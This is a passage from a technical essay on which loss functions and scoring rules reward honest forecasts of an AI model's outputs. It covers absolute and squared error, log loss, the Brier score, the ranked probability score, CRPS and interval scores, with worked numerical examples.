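The place-name explanation contains real information, and squared error rewards it. Under absolute error, a reader who has this explanation and reports means does worse than one who believes the feature is never active. If the reader realises that reporting medians minimises expected absolute error, they will report 0 everywhere, and the two explanations will tie. An explanation can improve on "never active" under absolute error only if it makes the reader at least 50 per cent sure that the feature is active on some words, and the feature is in fact active on those words more often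 than not. This is hard for a rare feature, and a description that narrowed the search from the whole language to a tenth of it would not improve the score.

Sales forecasters know this problem well. Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013), in *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, simulated demand for items that customers order only occasionally, such as spare parts. They compared three methods: exponential smoothing, which averages past demand with more weight on recent periods; Croston's method, which separately tracks order sizes and the time between orders; and the "zero forecaster", which always predicts 0.

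In one simulation, demand occurred in about a fifth of the periods and was almost always a single unit. The zero forecaster had the lowest mean absolute error (0.20, against 0.32 for both smoothing and Croston's method) but the highest mean squared error (0.202, against 0.169 for smoothing and 0.163 for Croston's method). It also came first under absolute error and last under squared error when order sizes varied more. When demand occurred in half of the periods, all three methods had mean absolute errors between 0.499 and 0.500. The theory predicts this, because every number between 0 and 1 is a median of a quantity that is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

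Prestwich and colleagues conclude that absolute error ranks these methods incorrectly. They take as an axiom that Croston's method is better than smoothing, which is better than always predicting 0, and they accept that some researchers will disagree. Absolute error correctly identifies the best forecaster of the median, but a business that stocks spare parts has no use for a median of 0.

The 2020 M5 forecasting competition used this kind of data. Teams predicted sales of Walmart products across 42,840 series. The University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page describes most of these as sporadic, with periods of no sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that they used a measure aimed at the mean of each series. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) advises that squared error is usually the better choice for such data, because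 the median is 0 whenever more than half of the values are 0, and the non-zero values are the important ones. The same argument applies to sparse features, since researchers want to know what makes a feature respond.

### Yes/no outputs

If the output is a label such as "flagged" or "not flagged", we can write it as 1 or 0 and ask the reader for a number between them. A reader who gives probability q to a 1 has a belief with mean q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q. Squared error rewards reporting the mean, so here it rewards readers for reporting their true probability. That one number describes the whole belief, because the probability of a 0 is 1 − q. With three or more possible values, the mean alone does not determine the probabilities.

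Absolute error looks like a milder version of the same test, but for yes/no outputs it is one minus the probability the reader gave to the answer that occurred, the loss that rewarded overconfidence about the risk score. The expected loss of a report r is

q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × r = q + (1 − 2q) × r

which is a straight line in r. A straight line that slopes has its lowest point at one end, so the best report is 1 if q is above one half and 0 if q is below it. A reader who believes 0.7 expects a loss of 0.42 if they report 0.7 and 0.30 if they report 1. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) uses this straight line to show that absolute error is not proper. The result agrees with the general rule about medians, since the median of a yes/no belief is whichever answer is more likely.

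Under absolute error, a reader can benefit from exaggerating without going all the way to 1. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider someone who believes an event has probability 0.6 but announces 0.65. The exaggeration raises their expected squared error from 0.24 to 0.2425 but lowers their expected absolute error from 0.48 to 0.47.

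Absolute error can lead an evaluator to prefer the worse of two explanations. Suppose a filter flags 70 per cent of messages that mention a changed bank account. One explanation leads readers to report a probability of 0.7 that such a message will be flagged. Another claims that the filter flags all of them, so readers report 1. The false explanation has the lower average absolute error (0.30 against 0.42), while the accurate one has the lower average squared error (0.21 against 0.30).

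Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, make absolute error proper by having the evaluator round each forecast to 0 or 1 before calculating the loss. The result is zero-one loss, which is proper but not strictly proper.

They also point out that an honest reader's expected absolute error, 2q(1 − q), equals the honest reader's expected Brier score when the evaluator sums over both outcomes. An evaluator who calculated only honest readers' expected scores would therefore miss the problem with absolute error. The curve 2q(1 − q) is concave, but the lines for absolute error cross it, which the lines for a proper rule never do. At q = 0.7, the curve is at 0.42 and the line for a report of 1 is at 0.30, so a reader expects a lower error from reporting 1 than from reporting 0.7.

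This applies when absolute error is measured against an outcome of 0 or 1. If the evaluator can read the model's own probability and compares the report with that instead, a reader who knows the probability no longer has a reason to move the report towards 0 or 1. For two outputs, this absolute error equals the total variation distance.

### Choosing a summary for the person who uses it

The mean is the right summary for anyone who cares about totals. If staff spend time on each message in proportion to its risk score, and 1,000 messages look just like the one in the running example, they should expect a total score of about 3,400, which is 1,000 times the mean. Using the median instead would give a total of 0. The median suits someone who wants to know about a single message and for whom each point of error is equally bad in either direction. If underestimates are worse than overestimates,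 a higher quantile is better, with α set by how many times worse they are.

A common argument for absolute error is that it is less sensitive to outliers. Suppose an evaluator tests an explanation on 101 inputs, and the reader's predictions are off by 1 on 100 of them and by 30 on the other. The large miss contributes 900 of the 1,000 points of total squared error (90 per cent), but 30 of the 130 points of total absolute error (23 per cent). With squared error, the comparison between two explanations could depend almost entirely on whether that one input was in the test set.

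In many fields, outliers are also suspect because an instrument may have failed or someone may have mistyped a number. This is a weaker reason for discounting them when the target is an AI model's output, since the evaluator can usually record the output exactly and run the model again to check it. A surprising output is probably something the model really does. If the explanation is meant to warn people about rare but extreme behaviour, a loss that plays down large misses works against that purpose. A larger test set is the better remedy for an unstable average, if it is feasible to collect one.

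Another argument is based on the noise in the data. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* shows that fitting a model by maximum likelihood is equivalent to minimising squared error if the noise follows a normal distribution, and absolute error if it follows a Laplace distribution, which produces large deviations more often. This may help someone decide how to fit a model. But both distributions are symmetric, so each one's mean equals its median, and the argument doesn't settle whether someone with a lopsided belief should report 3.4 or 0.

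Huber loss is a compromise between the two. It treats small misses like squared error and large ones like absolute error, with a threshold a that the evaluator chooses:

L(r, y) = ½(r − y)² if the miss is at most a

L(r, y) = a × |r − y| − ½a² if it is larger

*Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) explains why Australia's Bureau of Meteorology adopted Huber loss for temperature forecasts. The Bureau's staff thought the public would prefer five forecasts that each missed by 1°C to four perfect forecasts and one that missed by 4°C. Absolute error ranks these the other way. The staff also thought that a 9°C miss followed by a perfect forecast was better than misses of 8°C and 4°C. Squared error reverses that ranking, since the mean squared errors are 40.5 and 40 respectively. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C matches both preferences.

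The best report under Huber loss usually lies between the median and the mean. In the running example, it is about 1.86 with a threshold of 3. This number is harder to interpret than a mean or a median and depends on the threshold, so Huber loss makes sense mainly when the evaluator has a reason for the threshold, as the Bureau did.

Evaluators who care about extreme outputs sometimes examine them separately. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tests language models' predictions of people's questionnaire scores on a scale from 1 to 5. It warns that predictions close to the middle can achieve a competitive mean absolute error while underestimating extreme values, so it also analyses performance in the tails. Some caution in the predictions is appropriate, though, because a reader who is unsure whether a score will be extreme should report something less extreme under squared error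 as well.

Grading readers only on cases that turned out to be extreme would create a new incentive to exaggerate. In the running example, suppose the evaluator uses squared error but counts only messages that actually scored 4 or more. The reader can then ignore the possibility of a 0, because messages that score 0 aren't counted. Their best report becomes the mean of the remaining possibilities, (0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 10) ÷ 0.4 = 8.5, although they think a 0 is more likely than not. Gneiting proves more generally that weighting the loss by a function of the output changes the best report as if the reader had reweighted their belief by the same function. An evaluator can avoid the problem by selecting test cases using only what the reader sees, such as every message that mentions a new account.

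An evaluator can also learn about extremes by asking for several quantiles. Alongside the main M5 competition, the University of Nicosia ran a second one in which teams reported a median and four prediction intervals for the same sales data. In the running example, the evaluator could ask the reader for the 0.5-, 0.65- and 0.9-quantiles and add up the three pinball losses. The reader's best answers would be 0, 4 and 10.

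## Which losses reward a full forecast of discrete outputs?

Many outputs are classes rather than quantities. A model may pick answer B, refuse a request, label an email "spam", or produce a token, which is one of the word fragments that language models build text from. Unordered classes have no mean or median, but the reader can report a probability for each class. The evaluator then needs a loss that rewards reporting all of these probabilities honestly.

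### Log loss, the Brier score and the spherical score

Write P(k) for the probability that the reader reports for class k, and y for the class that occurs. The log loss is

−ln P(y)

The Brier score is the sum, over all classes k, of

(P(k) − o(k))²

where o(k) is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. With two classes, this is twice the squared error of a single reported probability. The spherical score, written as a loss, is

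1 − P(y) ÷ √(the sum, over all classes k, of P(k)²)

All three losses are strictly proper and equal zero when the reader gave probability 1 to what occurred. The first two are the most familiar. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

To prove that log loss is strictly proper, take a reader who believes Q and reports P. Chakraborty, Das and Lavoie (2015), in *How to show a probabilistic model is better*, split the expected loss in two by adding and subtracting ln Q(y):

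−Σ Q(y) ln P(y) = −Σ Q(y) ln Q(y) + Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y))

The first sum on the right is the Shannon entropy of the belief, which the report can't change. The second is the KL divergence, so we only need to show that it is positive unless P and Q are the same. For any positive t, ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only at t = 1, because the line t − 1 is a tangent to the logarithm's curve there. Setting t = P(y)/Q(y) gives

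Σ Q(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)) ≤ Σ Q(y) × (P(y)/Q(y) − 1) = Σ P(y) − Σ Q(y) ≤ 0

The sums run over the classes the reader thinks possible, so Σ Q(y) is 1 and Σ P(y) is at most 1. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence can't be negative. It is zero only if P(y) = Q(y) for each of these classes, which leaves no probability for any other class.

The Brier score rewards a full forecast because each of its terms is the squared error for a yes/no quantity, whether class k occurred, and squared error is lowest on average when the report is the true probability of a yes. Reporting any other distribution raises the expected loss by the sum of (P(k) − Q(k))² over the classes. For the spherical score, P and Q are vectors with one coordinate per class. The expected loss depends on the report only through the angle between the vectors, and is lowest when they point in the same direction.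 The vectors are then identical, because the coordinates of each add up to 1.

In the running example, we can treat the risk scores 0, 4 and 10 as three unrelated labels, with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The table compares an honest reader with one who exaggerates by reporting 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. Log losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

| Loss | Honest, if 0 occurs | Honest, if 4 occurs | Honest, if 10 occurs | Expected, honest | Expected, exaggerated |
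|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.511 | 2.303 | 1.204 | 0.898 | 1.003 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 1.26 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.605 |
| Spherical score | 0.115 | 0.853 | 0.558 | 0.322 | 0.350 |
| One minus P(y) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Exaggerating raises the expected loss under all three proper rules and lowers it only under the improper linear loss, shown in the last row.

### Should the other classes count?

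Log loss is a local rule, meaning that it depends only on the probability the reader gave to the output that occurred. The Brier and spherical scores also depend on how the reader divided the remaining probability among the other outputs.

With three or more classes, log loss is essentially the only local proper rule. In *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011) credit Bernardo with the exact form the loss must take, a(y) − λ ln P(y), where λ is positive and a(y) doesn't depend on the forecast P.

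For smooth losses, a short argument shows why the loss must be logarithmic when there are three or more classes. Suppose the loss is f_k(P(k)) when class k occurs. If the reader minimises expected loss by reporting their true belief Q, moving a little reported probability from one class to another can't help, so Q(k) × f_k′(Q(k)) must have the same value for every class. Now keep Q(1) fixed and move some belief from class 2 to class 3. The value for class 1 stays the same, so the value for class 2 must too, although Q(2) has changed. That value is therefore a constant, −λ, and the slope of f₂ at any probability t is −λ/t, which makes f₂ a logarithm. The argument fails with two classes because fixing one probability fixes the other, which is also why every two-class rule is local.

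An evaluator often sees only one output for each input, drawn at random from the model's own probabilities. In *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Du (2020) argues for using a local rule in this case, meaning one that depends only on the probability given to the output that occurred. The evaluator knows only that output, and a non-local rule can give a better score to a forecast that thought it less likely. Suppose the model outputs a 10. One reader gave 0.9 to a 0 and 0.1 to a 10. Another gave 0.001 to a 10 and split the rest evenly between 0 and 4. The first reader gave the actual output 100 times more probability, but has the worse Brier score, 1.62 against 1.50, because they put all their remaining probability on one wrong output. Log loss, which is local, favours the first reader, 2.30 against 6.91.

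Du also values log loss because it has a direct meaning. With base-2 logarithms, a loss one bit lower means that the reader gave twice the probability to the output that occurred. These ratios multiply across test inputs. A reader whose average log loss over 100 inputs is 0.1 nats lower than another's gave the full set of outputs e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the probability.

The strange result in the Brier example comes from scoring a single output, but propriety concerns average scores. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that the entropy term is the same for every forecaster, so a difference in average log loss estimates a difference in KL divergence, even if nobody observes the true probabilities. Similarly, a difference in average Brier score estimates a difference in squared distance. One sampled output per input is therefore enough to compare two explanations under either rule if there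 are many inputs. Locality matters more when the test set is small or when someone inspects individual scores.

One drawback of a local rule is that it can't give credit for a near miss. Bernardo held that only the probability placed on or very near the truth should count, but Gneiting and Raftery call this "subject to debate" and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for rules that take distance into account. The only local proper rule is logarithmic, so an evaluator who wants locality must also accept unlimited penalties.

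### Zero probabilities and clipping

If the reader assigns probability 0 to a class that then occurs, the log loss is infinite, and so is the reader's average over the whole test, however good the other forecasts were. This is fair in the sense that the reader called the outcome impossible, but explanations often contain words like "always" and "never", and a reader who takes them literally will report zeros. A baseline that forecasts with the frequencies of past outputs also assigns zero to any class that hasn't yet appeared. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest the quadratic score, which is equivalent to the Brier score, for cases where using log loss would mean dismissing such forecasts too quickly.

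Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, wanted bounded scores for an app that trains people to judge probabilities. With an unbounded score, one terrible prediction can outweigh all the others, and it takes many more predictions to measure a person's skill.

A bounded score gives readers little reason to get rare outputs right. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) works through a case with 100 labels, in which one has probability 0.901 and the other 99 have probability 0.001 each. When the scores are restated as losses, a reader who reports these probabilities expects a log loss of 0.778, while one who claims to be certain of the common label expects an infinite log loss. Their expected Brier losses are 0.188 and 0.198, and their expected spherical losses are 0.0989 and 0.0990. If the rare labels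 are the dangerous outputs that an explanation is supposed to warn about, the Brier and spherical differences are too small to be much use.

A common compromise is to clip the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so that anything below a floor c counts as c. With two classes, if the evaluator clips the reported probability of one class to lie between c and 1 − c and gives the other class the rest, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. If c is 0.01, a reader who believes a refusal has probability 0.0001 expects the same loss from reporting 0.0001, 0 or 0.01. The evaluator therefore can't distinguish the explanation "never refuses" from "refuses once in a thousand requests". Reports above 1 − c also all receive the same score for a given outcome.

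With three or more classes, clipping each probability separately is worse, because it makes the rule improper. Suppose the reader believes the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.02 and 0.38, and the floor c is 0.01. Reporting them honestly gives an expected log loss of 0.752. If the reader instead reports 0 for the middle class and scales up the others to 0.612 and 0.388, the evaluator still scores the middle class as 0.01, so the scored probabilities sum to 1.01 and the expected loss falls to 0.746. When c is small, reporting 0 in this way lowers the expected loss for any class whose probability the reader puts below about 2.7 times c, a multiple that approaches e as c shrinks.

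The evaluator can repair the rule by raising probabilities below c to c and shrinking the others in proportion until the total is 1, repeating the step if another class falls below c. This produces the allowed forecast with the lowest expected log loss under the reader's reported probabilities, so the reader has no reason to misreport them. In the example, the repair raises the expected loss from misreporting from 0.746 to 0.756, which is higher than the expected loss from reporting honestly.

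The floor on forecast probabilities also determines the penalty for a confident mistake. If a forecast assigns zero probability to an output that occurs, the penalty is 4.6 nats with a floor of 0.01 and 34.5 nats with a floor of 10⁻¹⁵. One such mistake in 100 test inputs adds 0.046 or 0.345 nats to the average loss, so two evaluators who both report log loss may get very different results from the same forecasts.

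### Accuracy and the most likely class

Many tests ask the reader for a single label and measure the proportion of correct answers. Maximising this proportion is equivalent to minimising the average zero-one loss, which elicits the mode because the expected loss of naming a class is one minus its probability. In the running example, the reader should name 0, and should give the same answer if their belief were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01.

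An explanation can improve a reader's accuracy only if it changes which class the reader thinks is most likely. Suppose a model refuses 40 per cent of requests that mention drug doses and 1 per cent of all others, and that a tenth of requests mention doses. A reader who knows only the overall refusal rate, 4.9 per cent, will always predict that the model answers. A reader who has learned the pattern from an explanation will make the same predictions, because the model is more likely to answer than refuse even when a request mentions doses. Both are right 95.1 per cent of the time. If they report probabilities instead, the explanation reduces the expected log loss from 0.196 to 0.118. Some evaluators use balanced accuracy or AUC when one class is rare, but those measures create other incentives.

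Accuracy is still a sensible choice if a user of the explanation will act on one guess and every wrong guess is equally harmful. It also lets people take part even if they would struggle to put numbers on their beliefs.

### Ordered classes

Ratings have an order, which log loss and the Brier score ignore. Suppose a model rates an essay 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. One reader gave probability 0.3 to a 7 and 0.7 to an 8, and another gave 0.3 to a 7 and 0.7 to a 0. Both forecasts have a log loss of 1.20 and a Brier score of 0.98. Yet the first reader has a better idea of how the model grades, and relying on that reader's forecast would have done less harm.

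The ranked probability score separates them. It turns the forecast into a series of yes/no questions: is the rating at most 0, at most 1, and so on up to 9? For each threshold k, let F(k) be the reader's total probability for ratings up to k. Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Interpretable Ensembles*, define the score for K ordered classes as

1/(K − 1) × the sum, over the first K − 1 classes k, of (F(k) − o(k))²

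where o(k) is now 1 if the output is at or below k and 0 if it is above.

The reader who thought 8 likely is wrong about only one threshold. They gave 0.3 to "at most 7", which was true, so their score is 0.7² ÷ 10 = 0.049. The reader who thought 0 likely gave 0.7 to each of the seven statements from "at most 0" to "at most 6", all of them false. Their score is 7 × 0.7² ÷ 10 = 0.343, seven times as high, because 0 is seven away from the true output of 7 and 8 is only one away.

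Each question has its own squared error, so the reader does best by answering each with the probability they actually believe. Together these answers determine the probability of every rating, so the whole score is strictly proper. In the running example, F is 0.6 for the four thresholds from 0 to 3 and 0.7 for the six from 4 to 9. Reporting these values honestly gives an expected score of (4 × 0.24 + 6 × 0.21) ÷ 10 = 0.222, while claiming to be certain of a 0 raises it to 0.34.

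Evaluators should include every possible rating when they calculate this score, even ratings that no reader considers likely. The score counts steps between listed ratings, so if the list contained only 0, 4 and 10, the gap between 0 and 4 would count as much as the gap between 4 and 10.

The ranked probability score can be too lenient when a reader splits probability between extremes. Suppose a reader gives probability 0.5 to an output of 0 and 0.5 to an output of 10. F is then 0.5 at every threshold, so the score is 0.25 whatever the model outputs, even a 5, to which the reader gave zero probability. Du objects to the same behaviour in the continuous version of the score. Log loss would penalise the 5 heavily, so an evaluator who cares about both distance and surprise may want to report both losses.

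### Free text

A language model's answer to an open question is also a discrete output, but there are too many possible answers to list a probability for each. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens.

The evaluator can simplify the problem by sorting answers into classes, such as "complies", "refuses" and "asks a question", and applying any of the losses above. The reader then has to predict the class of the model's answer, but not its wording. The evaluator should announce the sorting rule in advance, or the reader has to guess it too. If another language model does the sorting, the reader also has to predict its mistakes.

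The alternative is to score the exact string. A string's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, so the string's log loss is the sum of its tokens' log losses. The evaluator needs only the probabilities of the tokens that occurred. Shao and colleagues point out that this locality is a practical advantage, because the Brier and spherical scores would require the probabilities of all the other strings. They therefore apply those two scores to one token at a time. The total is still strictly proper, since a forecaster who gets every token's probabilities right also gets every string's right, but it is no longer the Brier or spherical score of the string.

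Predicting exact strings is much harder. The reader has to know the model's wording, its punctuation and how long its answers usually are, as well as what it will say. In practice the reader has to be a language model whose token probabilities the evaluator can read, because a person can't assign a probability to every possible next token.

When a forecast is scored on the exact output, knowing the model's wording can matter much more than knowing what it will do. Suppose the model refuses a request with its usual apology. One reader gave a refusal probability 0.9, but gave this wording only one chance in a million if the model refused. Their log loss is 0.11 for the refusal plus 13.82 for the wording, or 13.92 in total before rounding the parts. Another reader gave a refusal only 0.1, but knew the usual apology and gave it probability 0.5 if the model refused. Their total is 2.30 + 0.69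 = 3.00, which is much better than the first reader's, although the first reader would do much better if the evaluator scored only whether the model refused. Most explanations describe what a model does and contain little about its phrasing, so for them it is fairer to sort outputs into classes and score the forecast of the class.

When evaluators score strings, dividing each answer's log loss by its number of tokens to make long and short answers comparable makes the rule improper. If a model is equally likely to give a certain one-token answer or a certain ten-token answer, the reader gets the best expected score by reporting a probability of 0.91 for the short one instead of the true 0.5, because the loss on the long one is divided by ten. Dividing the total loss for the whole test by the total number of tokens is safer, since every reader is scored on the same outputs and the division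 can't change their ranking.

The choice of tokens to score also matters, because the reader forecasts each token after seeing the model's actual output up to that point. This is harmless if the evaluator adds up the losses over the whole string. But if the model writes a page of reasoning before its answer and the evaluator scores only the answer, the reader may have read the conclusion in the reasoning, and a good score would be weak evidence that the explanation is good.

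## Which losses reward a full forecast of continuous outputs?

Some outputs are numbers that can take any value in a range, such as a regression model's estimate of a house price or the score a reward model gives another model's answer during training. Researchers may also want to predict quantities inside a language model, such as a feature's activation or the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. A reader can't list a probability for each of infinitely many possible values, so they have to describe their belief in some other way. The way they choose limits which losses the evaluator can use.

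### Log loss on a density

A density is a curve p(y) over the possible outputs. The area under the curve between two values is the probability that the output falls between them, so the total area is 1. The log loss is −ln p(y), where y is the model's output. It is strictly proper for beliefs that have a density. The proof is the same as for classes, with integrals in place of sums.

A probability density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. A reader who is sure that an output lies between 2.9 and 3.1, and thinks all values in that range equally likely, reports a density of 5 there, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If the output falls in that range, their log loss is −ln 5 ≈ −1.61. A log loss of zero therefore has no special meaning for continuous outputs.

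The log loss also depends on the unit of the output. Recording the same outputs on a scale c times as large makes each forecast density c times as wide and 1/c as high, so every log loss rises by ln c. Changing a 0–10 scale to a 0–100 scale, for example, adds 2.30 to everyone's loss. The difference between two readers' losses stays the same, but the percentage difference changes. If an explanation lowers the log loss from 2.0 to 1.5 on the old scale, that is a 25 per cent reduction, but on the new scale the losses are 4.3 and 3.8, a reduction of only 12 per cent. Evaluators should therefore report the difference, which is 0.5 nats on both scales.

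A more serious problem is that when a model often repeats an exact value, a reader can lower their average log loss without limit. Suppose a reward model gives a score of exactly 3 on 10 per cent of the test inputs. A reader can keep 99 per cent of their probability where it was and spread the other 1 per cent over a tiny interval around 3. When the score isn't 3, their log loss rises by 0.01 nats. When it is 3, and the interval is a millionth of a unit wide, their density there is at least 10,000 and their log loss is −9.2 or lower. Each time they make the interval ten times narrower, their average loss falls by another 0.23 nats.

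Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem arose in a 2005 competition on predictive uncertainty. A reader who knows that 3 is common knows something useful, but their score depends mostly on how narrow they make the spike. The guarantee of honesty fails because a belief that gives positive probability to one exact value has no density. The belief in the running example, with all its probability on 0, 4 and 10, has no density either.

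### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, doesn't need a density. It uses the cumulative distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that the reader gives to an output at or below x. Let o(x) be 1 if the actual output y is at or below x, and 0 otherwise. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − o(x))² dx

where the integral runs over all thresholds x. In the running example, F is 0.6 between 0 and 4, 0.7 between 4 and 10, and 1 from 10 upwards. An honest reader's loss is

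- 4 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.3² = 1.18 if the output is 0
- 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.3² = 1.98 if the output is 4
- 4 × 0.6² + 6 × 0.7² = 4.38 if the output is 10

Weighting these losses by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 gives an expected loss of 2.22. This is ten times the expected ranked probability score for the same belief, because the ranked probability score averages over ten thresholds while CRPS adds up the whole area.

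CRPS rewards honesty for the same reason as the ranked probability score. At each threshold x, (F(x) − o(x))² is the Brier score for the question of whether the output is at or below x. CRPS is strictly proper, provided the beliefs have a finite mean. If a reader who believes Q reports P, the extra expected loss is the squared gap between the two cumulative distributions, integrated over all thresholds. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this divergence, unlike the KL divergence, stays the same if P and Q are swapped.

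The evaluator can also focus on extreme outputs by giving some thresholds more weight than others, and the rule stays proper. If only risk scores above 7 matter, the evaluator can integrate from 7 to 10 and still count every message. The honest reader in the running example then has a loss of 3 × 0.7² = 1.47 if the score is 10 and 3 × 0.3² = 0.27 otherwise. The reader has no reason to exaggerate the chance of a high score, but would have one if the evaluator discarded the messages with low scores. The weighted score ignores how the reader divides probability below 7.

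### CRPS and absolute error

There is another formula for CRPS, which is often easier to use:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over draws. In the running example, two draws differ by 4 with probability 0.12, by 10 with probability 0.36 and by 6 with probability 0.06, so E|X − X′| is 4.44. If the output is 0, the average distance from a draw to the output is 3.4, and the loss is 3.4 − 4.44/2 = 1.18, as before.

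A point prediction r is equivalent to a forecast that gives all its probability to r. Every draw is then r, so E|X − y| is |r − y|, E|X − X′| is zero, and CRPS equals absolute error. Absolute error rewards the median, so the median is the best report for a reader who has to put all their probability on one value, but a reader who can report a full forecast can do better. In the running example, a reader who claims to be certain of the median, 0, has an expected loss of 3.4, while the honest reader, whose forecast has the same median, has an expected loss of 2.22.

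The term −½E|X − X′| makes this difference because it subtracts more from the loss when the forecast is more spread out. If the evaluator used E|X − y| alone, the honest reader would expect a loss of 4.44 and could lower it by claiming certainty. CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss of the reader's α-quantile, averaged over all α between 0 and 1, whereas absolute error scores only the median (α = 0.5).

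Because of this link, Gneiting and Raftery recommend CRPS for comparing full forecasts with single numbers. An evaluator could use it to compare a person who reports probabilities with a simplified circuit that computes one activation per input. As with absolute error, the circuit will be at a disadvantage if its designers fitted it by minimizing squared error.

### Forecasts that are too narrow or too wide

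Suppose two readers both expect a reward score of about 3 and report normal forecasts centred on 3, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 3. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let z = (y − μ)/σ. Then

CRPS = σ × [z × (2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π]

log loss = ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + ½z²

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

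| Output | CRPS, spread of 1 | CRPS, spread of 3 | Log loss, spread of 1 | Log loss, spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 2.02 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 2.92 | 2.24 |
| 13 | 9.44 | 8.31 | 50.92 | 7.57 |

If the output is 3, the confident reader does better under both losses. If it is 5, two of the confident reader's standard deviations away, the cautious reader does better under both. At 13 the cautious reader still does better under both, but the margins differ greatly. CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so the confident reader's loss is about 14 per cent higher. Their log loss is 43 nats higher, so this one output could decide a test with hundreds of inputs.

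CRPS has the same unit as the output, so multiplying the outputs by 10 multiplies every CRPS by 10. Rescaling therefore preserves the ratios between readers' scores but not the differences, the reverse of log loss. An average of CRPS over many features mostly reflects those with large activations. Dividing each feature's activations by a constant, such as their standard deviation on separate data, corrects this without changing the reader's incentive to forecast honestly.

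A nonlinear change of scale can reverse a ranking by CRPS. If the output is 100, a point prediction of 50 beats one of 170, because it misses by 50 instead of 70. If the evaluator first takes logarithms, the misses become 0.69 and 0.53, and 170 wins. Log loss on densities keeps the same ranking, because a smooth change of scale adds the same amount to every reader's loss on a given output. When a quantity has two common scales, such as probability and logit, an evaluator who uses CRPS should choose one before seeing the results.

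A score can give credit for closeness and still be improper. One example is a tolerance score, which rewards readers for the probability they gave to values within, say, 1 unit of the output. Gneiting and Raftery tested this kind of score on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five runs of a weather model. Its standard deviation was that of the five runs multiplied by a factor r, which was the same for all forecasts. The actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested, so a good r should be above 1. CRPS was best at r = 1.62 and log loss at r = 2.41. The tolerance score was best at r = 0.02, so forecasters would have gained by claiming near-certainty in forecasts that typically missed by about 3 millibars.

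### Samples, quantiles and intervals

Few people can write down a density, and a language model may be no better at it. If the evaluator asks the model for a single number many times, with some randomness in its answers, the answers form a sample from an implied forecast. The evaluator can estimate the forecast's CRPS as the average distance from the answers to the output, minus half the average distance between pairs of different answers. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this estimate is unbiased. If the evaluator also pairs each answer with itself, those zero distances shrink the subtracted term and make the estimate too high. With five answers drawn from the belief in the running example, the expected loss rises from 2.22 to 2.66, so a reader with few samples scores worse than an equally good one with many.

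The unbiased estimate is safe only if the answers are random draws. A reader who can choose them could submit 0 and 10 as their two "samples". For any output on the scale, the average distance to the two answers is 5, and half the distance between them is also 5, so the loss is always zero. When readers choose their own numbers, the evaluator should treat the list as the forecast, with equal probability on each number. The loss in this example is then 2.5.

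Readers can also report a few quantiles, which the evaluator scores by adding up the pinball losses. Two quantiles make an interval. Let l and u be the ends of an interval that should contain the output with probability 1 − α, with probability α/2 on either side. The interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance from the output to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the output is inside. The reader pays for width and for misses, and does best by reporting the true α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles. For a 70 per cent interval, α is 0.3, so each unit of distance costs 6.67.

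Judging intervals by width and coverage separately can be misleading. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a series whose next value was much harder to predict at some times than at others, and compared three ways of making 95 per cent intervals. All three contained about 95 per cent of 100,000 outcomes. One formula gave the narrowest intervals, with an average width of 3.79, but their width fell to zero when the uncertainty was greatest. Intervals based on the true quantiles had an average width of 4.00 but a better average interval score, 9.55 against 10.64 (lower is better).

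The evaluator should ask for the two quantiles by name, because "Give a range that you are 70 per cent sure of" is ambiguous, as "predict the output" was. In the running example, one reader might answer 0 to 4, the shortest range that contains 70 per cent of their probability. Another reader with the same belief might answer 0 to 10, the range from their 0.15-quantile to their 0.85-quantile. Their expected interval scores are 16 and 10. The evaluator can't, in general, switch to a score for the shortest interval, because the shortest interval with a given probability is not elicitable, according to *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2024).

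Some readers may find it easier to say "about 3.4, give or take 4.5". If m is the reported mean and v the reported variance (the square of the "give or take" figure), the evaluator can charge

ln v + (y − m)²/v

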